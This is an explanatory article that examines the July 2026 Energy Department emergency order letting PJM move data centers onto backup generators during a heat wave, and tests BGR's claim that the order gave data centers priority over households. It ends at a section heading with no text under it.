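# The criticism that the July 2026 US heat-wave power order put data centers ahead of households

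## What did the Energy Department order during the July 2026 heat wave?

On June 30, 2026, as a heat wave approached, the US Department of Energy issued an emergency order to PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States. The order let PJM direct data centers and other very large electricity users to switch to their own backup generators if the region came close to blackouts. On July 3, the department extended the order by four days. The tech site BGR described the extended order in a headline as giving data centers priority, while other outlets described it as freeing power for home air conditioning.

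### How a grid runs short of power

PJM runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., from New Jersey to northern Illinois. It serves more than 67 million customers, according to PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), the letter that led to the June 30 order. PJM decides which power plants run and how much power they produce, but it doesn't own any plants or lines. It passes instructions to transmission owners, the utilities that own the high-voltage lines, such as Dominion in Virginia. These utilities work with the local distribution companies that deliver power to homes and businesses.

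The job requires precision because a grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to produce what customers are using at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators across the grid slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 cycles per second. A tiny drop is harmless, but a larger one makes plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage. This deepens the shortage, and the failure can spread across several states. An operator with no more supply to call on therefore has to reduce demand quickly.

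The grid operator much prefers to reduce demand by agreement. In demand response, customers accept payment in advance for promising to cut their use when the operator calls. Customers with a right to uninterrupted supply, including practically every household, make up the firm load, and the operator cuts their power only when everything else has failed. Load shedding means deliberately cutting customers off to keep the whole grid from failing. Utilities usually rotate the outages so that no neighborhood goes without power for the entire emergency.

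Operators use three levels of energy emergency alert (EEA), set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to tell each other how bad a shortage is. NERC writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's grids. At EEA 1, an operator has committed all the supply it has and is worried about its reserves. At EEA 2, it can no longer cover expected demand in the normal way and is using demand response and similar measures. At EEA 3, cutting off firm load is imminent or under way. The levels need not come in sequence, but before an operator asks for EEA 3, it must have every available plant online and have called on its demand-response agreements. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), the text of the July 3 extension, sets out the NERC standard that contains this requirement.

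Customers own backup generators and typically run them only during an outage, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) explains. Most burn diesel. Many cannot send power to the grid, but running them still reduces the demand on it. When a data center drawing 100 megawatts (MW) switches to its own generators, grid demand falls by 100 MW, which has the same effect on the balance between supply and demand as starting up a 100 MW power plant.

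### The law behind the order

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act dates from 1935 and allows the Energy Secretary, during an emergency, to require whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity he judges "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest." The definition of an emergency is broad, covering sudden increases in demand, shortages of electricity or of the equipment to produce and carry it, and "other causes." The Congressional Research Service reads the section as giving the department discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. It counts 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026 for which the department used this authority, 23 of them related to weather.

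In 2015, Congress set limits on 202(c) orders that override federal, state or local environmental rules. Such an order can last no more than 90 days without renewal and may apply only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and the department must keep the environmental harm as small as practicable. The department's 1981 rules allow a utility to rely on section 202(c) when supply falls short unexpectedly, but under those rules the utility "must solve long-term problems itself."

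Orders aimed at customers' generators are new. From 2000 to 2024, the department used its orders either to make certain power plants run or to connect the Texas grid temporarily to its neighbors. On January 22, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators nationwide that he would issue orders for backup generators in emergencies if plants on the grid were not enough and the generators did not serve critical facilities. The grid operator PJM presented its June request as a response to that letter, which had invited such requests.

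In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a different kind of 202(c) order, which had kept a Michigan coal plant from retiring. The court held that the section covers only risks that require an immediate response from the department in particular, and that planned plant retirements do not qualify. The ruling did not concern backup generators. An order lasting a few days during a heat wave, issued at the grid operator's request, looks much closer to the section's traditional use.

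### From the request to the expiry

PJM sent its request on June 27. It expected temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit across much of its region between June 29 and July 3, and above 100 in the territories of BGE, Pepco and Dominion, the utilities around Baltimore, Washington and much of Virginia. It had already called power plants and transmission lines back from maintenance where it could. It also asked for authority to direct backup generators at large loads, so that those sites would stop drawing on the grid when power was scarce. PJM said this could help it "avoid residential load shed at EEA level 3."

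Three days earlier, in preparation, PJM had added two steps to its emergency manual. The first is a warning to large users. When PJM takes the second, transmission owners and distribution companies work with those users to bring their generators online within 15 minutes. PJM asked the department to make clear that the utilities could take lawful steps to carry this out, "including by disconnecting large loads from utility source powers." Wright's July 3 order lets PJM call on the utilities to implement it "as needed" but does not mention disconnection.

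The order ran from 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on June 30 to 11:59 p.m. on July 3, according to the Department of Energy's docket page, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). On July 3, PJM asked for three more days in its *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33* (2026). It wrote that it had come close to using the generators on the evening of July 2 but had not done so. Wright granted the extension the same day and set it to end at 11:59 p.m. on July 7, a day later than PJM had requested.

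The two July 3 documents differ slightly on the peak forecast for Saturday, July 4. PJM forecast about 148,725 MW, while the department, purporting to quote PJM's letter, gives 140,000 MW. The discrepancy probably made no difference, since both figures are far below the peaks forecast for the first days of the heat wave. PJM based its case for an extension not on record demand but on the near miss of July 2 and the strain of prolonged heat on equipment, which makes plants and lines more likely to fail without warning.

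### The terms, clause by clause

The extension has ten lettered clauses. Its clause A is the same as the original order's, which PJM's extension request reproduces, except for the date. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* describes the June 30 order, and its description also matches the extension on the exemptions, the reporting duty and the environmental conditions.

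Clause A lets PJM direct "backup generation resources," a term that covers standby generators, equipment wired directly to a site and batteries, whether or not they are synchronized with the grid. Wright explained in the preceding pages that he meant generators at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites, and PJM's request set the threshold at 50 MW of peak demand at a single connection point. Without those limits, the clause would seem to cover a supermarket's backup generator too. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt across the year, so 50 MW would supply roughly 40,000 homes.

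PJM may use this power only "as a last resort before declaring an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) 3," or once an EEA 3 is in force. PJM placed the step after exhausting available power plants and demand response, and before lowering voltage or cutting off firm load. A forecast of hot weather, a high price or an EEA 1 is therefore not enough to trigger it. Much of the argument over priority depends on how late in an emergency PJM can use this power.

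PJM can choose whether to call on the generators, but Clause B requires their owners to comply once it does. When the emergency ends, the owners get enough time to shut the generators down in an orderly way.

Clause C exempts any backup generator that serves "a critical reliability or backup need." Wright's list has these in it:

- defense and homeland security sites, first responders and air traffic control
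- hospitals and 911 call centers
- water treatment and wastewater plants
- natural gas pipelines and gathering facilities
- "other similar facilities"

The exemption keeps PJM from ordering a hospital onto its emergency generators while the grid is still up, which would leave patients without backup power if a generator failed. It does not guarantee the hospital power from the grid. Data centers are not on the list of exempt facilities. Some of them presumably host systems for hospitals or emergency services, and Wright did not define "similar," so their operators might be able to argue for an exemption.

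Three clauses deal with pollution. Under clause D, the generators may run only at the times and within the limits that PJM sets. Under clause E, their owners must still meet "ancillary" environmental duties such as monitoring, reporting and recordkeeping "to the maximum extent feasible." Under clause H, the ordinary rules apply again when the order expires. PJM had asked for an explicit statement that large loads could run their generators regardless of environmental limits in federal, state or local law. Wright did not include one, but this probably made little difference to PJM because the 2015 amendment already lets an emergency order override conflicting environmental rules.

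Clause F requires that, within one day after any date on which PJM directs generators to run, it notify the department and supply a list of all those generators. PJM must also provide information on the environmental and other effects if the department asks. The clause does not require either party to publish the list.

The two remaining substantive clauses concern money. Clause G refers payment questions to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power, and allows costs to be recovered. Clause I prevents a generator that runs under the order from counting as a capacity resource, the kind of future supply PJM pays for in its capacity auctions. A data center therefore cannot cite its emergency generation as an addition to the supply in PJM's long-term plans.

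### The emergency that Wright declared

PJM forecast a peak of 159,563 MW for July 1 and about 162,860 MW for July 2. The July 2 figure was a possible record when PJM sent its letter. The forecast later rose to 166,304 MW, according to The Energy Mag, above the summer record of 165,563 MW set in 2006.

The department cited these forecasts alongside NERC's assessment of the coming summer. NERC expected PJM's available supply to exceed peak demand by a comfortable 26%. But if extreme heat raised demand while plants broke down or lost output, NERC expected this reserve margin to fall to 3.8%. On a peak of around 160,000 MW, that leaves roughly 6,000 MW to spare, the output of a handful of large power stations, in a region of 67 million customers. The 3.8% was a projection for a bad day at some point in the summer, not a measurement of July 2. There was still reason to take it seriously, because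 PJM's demand in 2025 had peaked at more than 160,000 MW, above the 159,000 MW that NERC had projected for extreme conditions that year.

Wright attributed the shortage to more than the weather. Quoting an earlier NERC report, he wrote that demand in PJM was growing at its fastest pace in years, "driven primarily by data centers," while plants were retiring and new projects were running late. He also described tens of gigawatts of backup generation (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW) at data centers and other large sites as a largely untapped way to prevent blackouts. The department thus presented data centers as both a main cause of the shortage and part of the remedy, which helps explain why the order attracted such opposite headlines.

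### The other order of June 30

The department issued a second emergency order for PJM on the same day. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-32 Regarding Specified Resources* (2026), the emissions waiver order, let PJM keep listed power plants running past limits in their permits. Many plants have permits that cap their emissions of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxide or carbon monoxide, their release of wastewater, or the fuel they may burn. In a long heat wave, a plant can reach such a cap and have to stop. Emissions under the order would not count toward the plants' 30-day or 12-month averages.

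The waiver added supply, whereas the backup-generation order would have reduced demand. Under the waiver, PJM could run a listed plant beyond its permit whenever it needed the output to meet expected demand, but it had to report to the department daily. Unlike the backup-generation order, the waiver did not require the region to be on the brink of EEA 3. On July 2 the department extended the waiver to July 6. It later set the backup-generation order to expire on July 7.

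### The 2026 series

The July order was one of a series. The table covers the 2026 orders that gave PJM or the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central and western states, authority over backup generators. It draws on the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), which lists every order from that year.

| Issued | Grid operator | In force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 26 | PJM | To January 31, extended to February 2 | Backup generators |
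| May 18 | PJM | To May 20 | Backup generators |
| June 30 | PJM | To July 3, extended to July 7 | Backup generators |
| July 14 | PJM | To July 21 | Power plants and backup generators |
| July 20 | Southwest Power Pool | To July 21 | Power plants and backup generators |
| July 26 | Southwest Power Pool | To August 3, extended to August 10 | Power plants and backup generators |
| September 1 | PJM | To September 8 | Power plants and backup generators |
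| September 17 | PJM | To September 18 | Power plants and backup generators |
| October 12 | PJM | October 13 to 16 | Power plants and backup generators |

The department issued the January order in response to Winter Storm Fern. It issued the May order during an early hot spell, when many plants were down for seasonal maintenance and PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak. From July 14, the department combined the two kinds of relief in single orders. The authority was becoming routine by then, with PJM receiving it in seven separate orders in under nine months.

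The wording changed somewhat across successive versions, mostly before the heat wave. In January, clause A of the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* named data centers, and clause E preserved any duty to pay fees or buy allowances for the extra emissions. By May, the department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) still named data centers in clause A but no longer included the sentence about fees. The June 30 version of clause A dropped data centers. Removing the sentence about fees does not excuse anyone from paying, but it removes the language that had settled whether those duties still applied.

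Later orders kept the same trigger. In its summary of each order through October 12, the department describes backup generators as a last resort before or during an EEA 3, and PJM repeated those terms in its September 1 request. PJM's requests changed slightly. In its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) of July 13, PJM still sought authority over generators "at large loads," but left out the 50 MW definition and the passage about disconnecting customers from utility power.

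## What does the claim of "priority" mean, and who made it?

The claim that data centers got priority comes mainly from a short article by Briley Kenney, which the technology site BGR published on July 7, 2026, the day the extended order expired. Its headline begins "Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups" and continues "But Data Centers Get Priority."

### The BGR article

Kenney gave two inconsistent descriptions of the order. Kenney called it "a catch" that the emergency power "is for 'major facilities,' which include data centers," which would mean that data centers receive something other customers don't. But Kenney explained in the same paragraph that these facilities would have to give up grid power and rely only on backup power, in the hope that this "will ease the strain on the grid for residents."

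The headline and the article's main complaint both follow the first description. Kenney objected to "dedicated power, backup or not, going to largely unnecessary services" when the region was close to an emergency. By saying "backup or not", Kenney skips over the most important point, which is that a data center can take electricity from households if it draws on the grid but not if it runs on an on-site generator.

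Kenney also noted that the order did not apply to first responders, air traffic control or water treatment. This exemption protects those services' own backup power, but in an article about who gets emergency power, it sounds as if the government had provided for data centers but not ambulances.

The article has two smaller problems. Kenney placed the last resort before "an Energy Emergency Alert" without saying that the alert is Level 3, so the step sounds much earlier than it is. The article also cites an assurance from the utility Duke that it could meet demand. Duke's large service area in the Carolinas lies outside PJM, so its assurance is weak evidence about PJM's supply.

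The second half of the article moves from the order to the water that Amazon's data centers use, noise that disturbs zoo animals, and local harms listed by the World Resources Institute, a research organization, including higher utility bills and pollution. Kenney seems to object mainly to the growth of AI data centers in general, and to have used the order as an occasion to write about it. Those complaints may well be sound, but they don't depend on the order Wright signed.

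### The same order under other headlines

Four days earlier, TechRadar had presented the order the opposite way. The headline of its article *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* ends with "to free up power for AC usage." CNN's headline had almost the same phrase, and Gizmodo's was about getting data centers to "Stop Draining the Grid." The news aggregator page *Energy Department Orders Data Centers to Tap Backup Power* (Byoviral, 2026) lists both headlines.

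The sharpest contrast with BGR is Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026), published in January, when the department issued its first order of this kind for PJM. The department used essentially the same authority then, but in that case households came first.

Other reporters wrote about restrictions on data centers. *Extreme heat drives record demand threat as America's largest grid prepares emergency measures* (Betz, 2026), in Fox Business, described an authority that could temporarily reduce some data centers' power use. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026), in the trade publication Utility Dive, used the industry's word, "curtail." *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026), in Politico's E&E News, reported that PJM could "potentially force"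 data centers onto diesel generators. This coverage continued into the autumn, when *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026), in The National, covered the October order as a possible problem for the facilities.

Some of this coverage was inaccurate too. TechRadar's summary said Wright had urged data centers to use generators, while the article below it said he had ordered them to switch, and then that they had "been given permission to disconnect from the grid." The June 30 document let PJM instruct data centers to switch later if it had to, so none of the three descriptions was quite right. In late July, Spotlight PA (2026) reported that PJM said it had not required any data center to move to backup generation.

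Bloomberg's word "divert" is also imprecise, because PJM cannot steer one customer's unused electricity to a particular home. When a large user leaves the grid, the power it was drawing becomes available to everyone still connected, including shops, factories and smaller data centers. Households benefit because they make up much of the remaining demand and this step comes just before PJM would start cutting customers off.

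The number of outlets that wrote about air conditioning is weak evidence for their version, because officials had supplied that version. In the Department of Energy's June 30 press release, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026), Wright promised Americans the energy "to power and cool their homes." PJM similarly told the public that utilities could move data centers to backup generation "if necessary to avoid outages for residential and other customers," according to Beasley's *Operator Warns of Record Power Demand as Heat Continues* (2026). The lettered clauses of the order mention neither homes nor air conditioners. To judge who was right, we need to compare those clauses with a specific claim, and "priority" is still too vague for that.

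### Four things "priority" could mean

The word could stand for any of these claims:

- Data centers receive emergency electricity that households do not.
- Data centers stay on the grid longer than they should, while other people are already making sacrifices.
- Data centers get permission to pollute, because the order lets their generators run when environmental rules would otherwise stop them.
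- Other people pay for a shortage that data centers helped to cause.

BGR's headline and its phrase "dedicated power" suggest that it is making the claim about emergency electricity. The text of the order is enough to test that claim. The other three claims depend on PJM's emergency procedures, air quality and electricity bills.

### Does the order send electricity to data centers?

The Department of Energy's July 3 order does not reserve grid power for data centers, supply them with generators or fuel, or give them priority for reconnection after an outage.

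The facilities already own the generators. In its May order, the Department of Energy quoted PJM's request for authority over "customer-owned backup generation facilities." In June PJM asked that large users run such equipment "instead of grid power." So a data center that follows PJM's direction draws less power from the grid.

Kenney's word "dedicated" is accurate in one respect, because many backup generators cannot feed the grid and can power only the site where they stand. But this undercuts the complaint, since nobody could send that electricity to a home instead. Closing the data center would free no more grid power than running it entirely on generators, though it would spare the neighbors the exhaust.

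The best support for BGR's version is in the order's preamble, where Wright cited President Trump's July 2025 plan for winning the AI race. The plan calls for upgrading the grid to support data centers, so a reader could fairly conclude that the administration wants the industry to grow. But the preamble gives reasons for the order and does not allocate electricity to anyone. The part of the plan that Wright relied on also recommends using existing backup power to support the grid and finding "new and novel ways for large power consumers to manage their power consumption."

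People who have data centers as customers or clients treated these orders as a burden on the data centers. In January PJM sent large users its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* ("behind the meter" means on the customer's side of the electricity meter). One of its stated purposes was to tell them "what is being asked of them." After the May order, Lauterbach, Hellreich and Rollinson, lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn, advised in *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* that companies in the industry might pay more attention to "curtailment risk," the risk of having to cut their use of grid power, when they negotiate contracts. A company that expected extra electricity in an emergency would have no reason to guard against that risk.

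The industry's public response was milder but consistent with this. Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Wittenberg and Storrow that facilities would use backup power "if directed and where appropriate." He described this as a way to reduce strain on the grid and keep other people connected.

### How the misreading can arise

The phrase "emergency backup power for data centers" can mean either power that data centers keep for emergencies or power that someone gives to data centers during an emergency. The second meaning comes easily to mind because governments send generators to hospitals and shelters after hurricanes.

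The department's own wording makes the mistake easier. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) announced the May order, which authorized PJM to "deploy backup generation resources at data centers and other major facilities." Grid engineers use "resources" to mean machines that produce electricity and "deploy" to mean switching them on where they stand, but other readers may think the resources are being delivered to those sites. Kenney put "major facilities" in quotation marks, and the phrase does not appear in the July 3 order, so it probably came from an announcement that reused the May wording.

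The June 30 press release could have a similar effect. In it, the Department of Energy estimated that "more than 35 GW of unused backup generation remains available nationwide." The estimate doesn't mention ownership, so it makes private equipment sound like a public reserve for the government to distribute. A reader with that impression who then learns that the order is about data centers will naturally ask why data centers should get the reserve.

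### Who else made the claim

Very few others made this claim. No other major outlet seems to have said that the order gave data centers emergency power ahead of households, and no prominent politician seems to have said so either. Several critics made similar criticisms that week, but most of them were making one of the other three complaints.

The progressive news site Common Dreams came closest to making this claim, writing on July 2 that some Americans were "being forced to share the precious cool air with data centers," though sharing is different from coming second. The article also correctly reported that PJM could require data centers to run their diesel generators to reduce the risk of outages. It then discussed the generators' fumes, using an example from Lowell, Massachusetts, which is outside PJM's territory.

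Guancha ran a blunter headline in Chinese, *AI数据中心“抢电”，美居民陷入两难* (2026), which translates roughly as "AI data centers 'grab power,' leaving US residents in a dilemma." The article retells Politico's July 1 report and describes the order accurately. The dilemma it describes is between the risk of blackouts and the pollution from diesel generators. As with BGR, someone who read only the headline would understand the order differently from someone who read the article.

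Two critics of that pollution assumed that data centers would leave the grid. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, warned that PJM's states were heading for a build-out of data centers without a reliable way to power them, which would lead to emergency orders to run highly polluting equipment. Elena Schlossberg, who runs a group opposing data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, joked bitterly to Wittenberg and Storrow about spending the Fourth of July "breathing in diesel fumes." According to Guancha, she didn't want the grid to fail either, but felt that residents were trapped either way. Her objection makes sense only if the generators replace grid power, so it cannot support the idea that data centers were receiving more grid power.

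The climate campaign group 350.org complained mainly about cost. The title of its July 3 press release, *US heatwave* (2026), ends with a demand to "protect people, not data centers." The release never mentions the order, although the demand sounds like a reply to it. The group wanted Congress to halt new data centers and to stop utilities from disconnecting households that cannot pay. Candice Fortin, who manages its energy affordability campaigns, argued that households were again paying the most "for a crisis they didn't cause."

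A dispute in Henrico County, Virginia, fed the same resentment. 404 Media's *County With 37 Data Centers Asks Schools to 'Conserve Electricity'* reports that the county manager emailed thousands of employees on June 26 asking them to save electricity, because the rate for county and school buildings was about to rise by 25%. The advice included closing the blinds and turning off computers. The email was about the county's bills, and he sent it four days before Wright signed the order. But it gave critics an example of public employees being asked to cut back in a county with many data centers, and Common Dreams used it in its article on the heat wave.

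The complaint about staying on the grid too long was also based on requests to save electricity. 350.org objected that grid operators were asking families to use less while data centers consumed power around the clock. Wittenberg and Storrow reported that, under PJM's procedures, an order to use the generators would come only after PJM had urged consumers to limit their energy use.

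## Who would lose power first in an emergency?

In a shortage that builds over several hours, data centers and other large loads would go off the grid before utilities cut power to any household. But PJM would ask households to save electricity before it had data centers switch to their generators. The critics who objected to the conservation requests were therefore right about the sequence, and the headlines about freeing up power for homes were also accurate.

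The sequence comes from Attachment O of Manual 13, the emergency manual that PJM (2026) revised on June 24, six days before the Energy Department issued its order. Attachment O applies only if PJM requests a 202(c) order and the department grants one, as PJM's dispatch manager told its members that day in *Manual 13, Emergency Operations* (Dajewski, 2026). Without an order, PJM would go straight from calling up every available power plant to warning of load shedding, and data centers would have no special duty to disconnect from the grid first.

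### The sequence of cuts

When it runs short of power, PJM expects to go through these steps:

1. The day before, PJM issues an alert, declares EEA 1 and notifies the Energy Department. If it may need the generators, it also posts a notice so that utilities can contact large loads in advance.
2. On the day itself, PJM calls on demand response. The customers in these programs have 30, 60 or 120 minutes to cut their use, and the cut is mandatory.
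3. At about the same time, PJM appeals to the public to save electricity and declares EEA 2. The appeal is to all users, including data centers, but nobody has to comply.
4. PJM brings in all the supply it can still find. It runs plants above their usual maximum, buys emergency power from its neighbors and recalls power it was exporting. Utilities turn off nonessential lights and equipment in their own offices.
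5. PJM issues a backup-generator warning, which tells each affected transmission owner how many megawatts of large load it should expect to move.
6. PJM issues the backup-generator action. The large loads then have 15 minutes to switch to their generators.
7. PJM warns utilities to prepare for load shedding and declares EEA 3.
8. PJM orders utilities to lower the voltage on local lines, usually by 5%.
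9. PJM orders load shedding. Utilities have five minutes to cut off the amount it specifies.

Under the June version of the procedure, PJM would issue the load-shedding warning as soon as it had told large loads to switch to backup generators, so EEA 3 would begin while data centers were still starting them. Under the January version, PJM would first have waited for transmission owners to report that they had tried to reach the data centers. A declaration of EEA 3 under the June version would not mean that any household had lost power or that the generators had failed.

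PJM would move large loads onto their backup generators to maintain its reserves, the spare supply it must hold in case a big power plant fails. Reserves can run low while there is still enough power for everyone, so data centers could spend an evening on their generators without any household losing electricity to load shedding.

The need for reserves also explains why PJM lowers the voltage so late. Many appliances draw slightly less power at a lower voltage, and PJM counts this saving as part of its reserves, so it doesn't want to use it up early. In recent tests, the saving was only 0.7% of demand across the region, or about 1,100 MW at a peak of 160,000 MW.

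PJM calls the steps in its manual the "most probable sequence," and its operators may change the order or take several steps at once. The sequence suits a heat wave forecast days ahead much better than a sudden failure. If a large plant or a major line fails without warning, 15 minutes may be too long to wait for data centers, while utilities can shed load in five. If the grid's frequency falls far enough, automatic equipment cuts off customers before any operator makes a decision. Some households could therefore lose power in a sudden failure while data centers were still on the grid.

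Attachment O also covers overloaded transmission lines, for which PJM would pick the large loads that contribute most to the overload. In June PJM changed the manual so that transmission emergencies no longer trigger energy emergency alerts (EEAs), but Wright's order lets PJM use the generators only as a last resort before an EEA 3 or during one. It is therefore unclear whether PJM could use them for an overloaded line when the region as a whole had enough power.

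### Which customers come before which

The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, described the new procedure as a last resort to avoid outages "for residential and other retail customers." It also said the generators would be used before voltage reduction or load shedding. This is the best evidence against the idea that data centers would keep their power while homes lost theirs.

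The sequence looks less favorable to households at the earlier steps. By the time PJM calls on the generators, a family may have spent the afternoon with the thermostat turned up because PJM asked the public to save power. A data center that isn't in a demand-response program could have drawn its full supply from the grid throughout. The family would cut back first, though its cut is voluntary and fairly small, while the data center's would be compulsory and large. In August, PJM proposed reducing some large loads before using existing demand response if they had not secured enough new supply of their own, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

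If the emergency reached load shedding, the local utilities would choose whom to cut off. PJM requires their plans to recognize critical users:

- hospitals, police, fire stations, 911 centers and wastewater plants
- facilities that power stations and substations need in order to run
- natural gas facilities that supply power plants
- telecommunications facilities

Data centers are not on this list, though some owners might argue that theirs count as telecommunications. PJM also tells utilities to rotate the outages where feasible and to consider limiting the number of customers affected. A large data center is a single customer that can use as much power as tens of thousands of homes. If one were still on the grid at this point, that advice would seem to favor cutting it off before a neighborhood. But the manual does not require utilities to cut off large loads first once load shedding begins.

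Under its operating agreement, PJM may not order load shedding in one zone (roughly, one utility's territory) only because another zone is short of power. It has more freedom to call on backup generators. PJM would start with the large loads in the zone that is short, but it could then turn to large loads in zones with power to spare. Dajewski (2026), in an earlier set of slides for *Manual 13, Emergency Operations*, told members on June 1 that PJM would try to use all of this backup generation, wherever it was, before moving to later steps. So a data center in New Jersey might have to run its generators to protect homes in Virginia, as long as the lines could carry the power south.

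### From the control room to the data center

PJM sends the instruction to the transmission owners in a broadcast known as an all-call. They pass it to the distribution companies and to the load-serving entities, the companies that sell customers their electricity. These companies then contact the data center. PJM explained in its January notice that the transmission owners wanted communications to go through the account representatives who already dealt with each large customer.

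All of this has to happen within 15 minutes of PJM's all-call. If the message takes ten minutes to reach the right person, only five remain to make the switch. The backup-generator warning therefore matters because it gives everyone in the chain a chance to get ready before the all-call.

PJM knew little about these generators at first. In January, PJM spokesman Jeffery Shields told Utility Dive that it didn't yet know which sites had generators, how quickly they could switch to them or how they were connected. In April, Hatch (2026), in *Manual 13 Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure Summer Prep*, asked how many megawatts in each zone could switch to generators immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour or later. He asked for answers by May 12 and planned a drill for May 19, which fell in the middle of the May hot spell.

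Attachment O covers only load that can switch to backup power within 15 minutes. A data center that needs half an hour would not help PJM at that step, even if its generators could run all night. It might then stay on the grid while utilities began cutting off other customers, unless its own utility cut it off too.

Data centers return to the grid through the same chain of instructions. They wait for their utilities to say they can stop their generators, and the utilities wait for PJM. If 1,000 MW of demand returned at once, it could recreate the shortage that the generators had just relieved.

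### Could a data center refuse?

A data center without an exemption appears to have no legal right to refuse. In January, PJM wrote of that month's order, "By the Order's express language, this is a requirement," and the July extension also requires owners to comply once PJM calls on them. The main exemption is for generators that serve a critical need, which PJM said would depend on the facts of each case. Fifteen minutes is too short to argue about those facts, so a data center that wanted an exemption would need to settle it with its utility beforehand.

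It is unclear whether anyone could make a data center comply in time. In January, analysts at the research firm Capstone argued that grid operators had no mechanism for dispatching these generators and no way to pay owners who weren't already in demand-response programs, according to Utility Dive. They called the orders "a political tactic to appear more prepared." PJM has since addressed part of this criticism by writing a detailed procedure, but it still has no direct control over the generators.

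An earlier draft of Attachment O would have given utilities much more control. Transmission owners were to coordinate with large loads and "disconnect them from utility source power," either by remote control or by sending staff to open the equipment by hand. The data center's generators would then have started automatically, as in an ordinary outage, whether or not its managers agreed.

In a marked-up version from June 4, PJM (2026) struck out this language. Large loads would now "operate on" backup generation, and utilities would support communication with them. PJM also softened the statement of purpose so that a 202(c) order would "allow" the generators to run rather than "direct" them to, though a later step still uses "directed." PJM's January procedure had not mentioned disconnection either, so the idea appeared and was dropped within a few months.

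It isn't clear who asked for the change. The only name in the comments on the June 4 draft is "DLC," probably Duquesne Light Company, a Pittsburgh utility whose staff attended that day's committee meeting. DLC asked for a table showing how many megawatts each transmission owner could move and for guidance on what counted as a large load, neither of which concerned disconnection. PJM refused the table because the amounts would change with each event, but agreed to add a note that "large load" meant data centers for the time being.

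The change most likely came from the transmission owners as a group. Dajewski reported that PJM had met with them and with power plant owners several times in the preceding three weeks and had worked their feedback into the text. The transmission owners also had a plausible motive, since their staff would have had to cut off some of their largest customers and might have been blamed if a generator then failed to start. But this is a guess, and data center companies also had an obvious interest in the change.

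The committee votes on the manual changes don't settle the question. The members' Operating Committee approved the changes on June 4 with 12 objections, according to PJM's *Minutes, Operating Committee* (2026). The Markets and Reliability Committee endorsed them on June 24 with one objection, according to PJM's *Minutes, Markets & Reliability Committee* (2026). Neither set of minutes gives the objectors' names or reasons. Both votes covered a revision of the whole manual, so the objections may have had nothing to do with data centers.

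The utility no longer has an instruction to open the switch itself, so PJM depends on the data center to act. Attachment O has no penalty or next step if a site stays on the grid. The data center must still comply with the federal order, but any legal action would come after the emergency, too late to help the households that had lost power.

PJM also left in place a passage elsewhere in the manual about generators on the customer's side of the meter. It lets owners decide whether to run their generators when asked to help ease a problem in the wholesale market. An owner who didn't want to run a generator might cite this passage to justify refusing. That argument looks weak, because a federal emergency order would presumably override a grid operator's manual. Still, PJM could have removed the ambiguity in June but didn't.

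Utilities still have some means of cutting off a data center. PJM's operators keep "absolute authority to order load shed," and a utility that received such an order could presumably meet it by disconnecting a data center that had refused to switch. PJM hadn't given up on disconnection either. Three days after its members endorsed the softer text, it asked the Energy Department to confirm the power to disconnect, but the July 3 extension did not answer that request. A data center that ignored the instruction to switch would be taking a risk, but PJM would have no guarantee of getting the electricity back within 15 minutes.

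### What the switch could save

An example with invented numbers shows how much compliance matters. Suppose one zone is still 1,500 MW short after PJM has used demand response and every available power plant, 1,000 MW of large load in the zone can switch in time, and each home is using 3 kilowatts (kW) on a hot afternoon. Dividing the remaining shortage by 3 kW gives the number of homes whose demand would match it.

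| Large load that switches | Load shedding still needed | Equivalent number of homes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 MW | 500,000 |
| 500 MW | 1,000 MW | About 333,000 |
| 1,000 MW | 500 MW | About 167,000 |

If all the large loads switch to their generators, the equivalent of about 333,000 homes keep their power. Each 100 MW data center that fails to switch lowers that number by about 33,000. Even with full compliance, the zone is still 500 MW short and some customers lose power. Everyone keeps power only if the shortage is no bigger than the load that can switch.

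The real figures would differ, mainly because utilities shed load by cutting off whole circuits, which also serve shops, offices and small factories. Fewer homes would lose power than the table shows, and many businesses would lose it too. The 3 kW figure is an assumption for a home with its air conditioning running.

Rotating the outages would spread them over more people. If the shortage lasted four hours and each outage lasted one, 500 MW of load shedding would cut power to about 667,000 homes for an hour each. Without the generators, 2 million homes would lose power for an hour each.

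The example also leaves out lower voltage and help from large loads in neighboring zones, either of which could shrink the remaining 500 MW. That figure could also grow, because some generators might not start and others might already be running. The Capstone analysts pointed out that some backup generators take part in demand response. PJM would have used those in step 2, so it couldn't count them again in step 6.

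## Were data centers switched to their generators on July 2 and 3?

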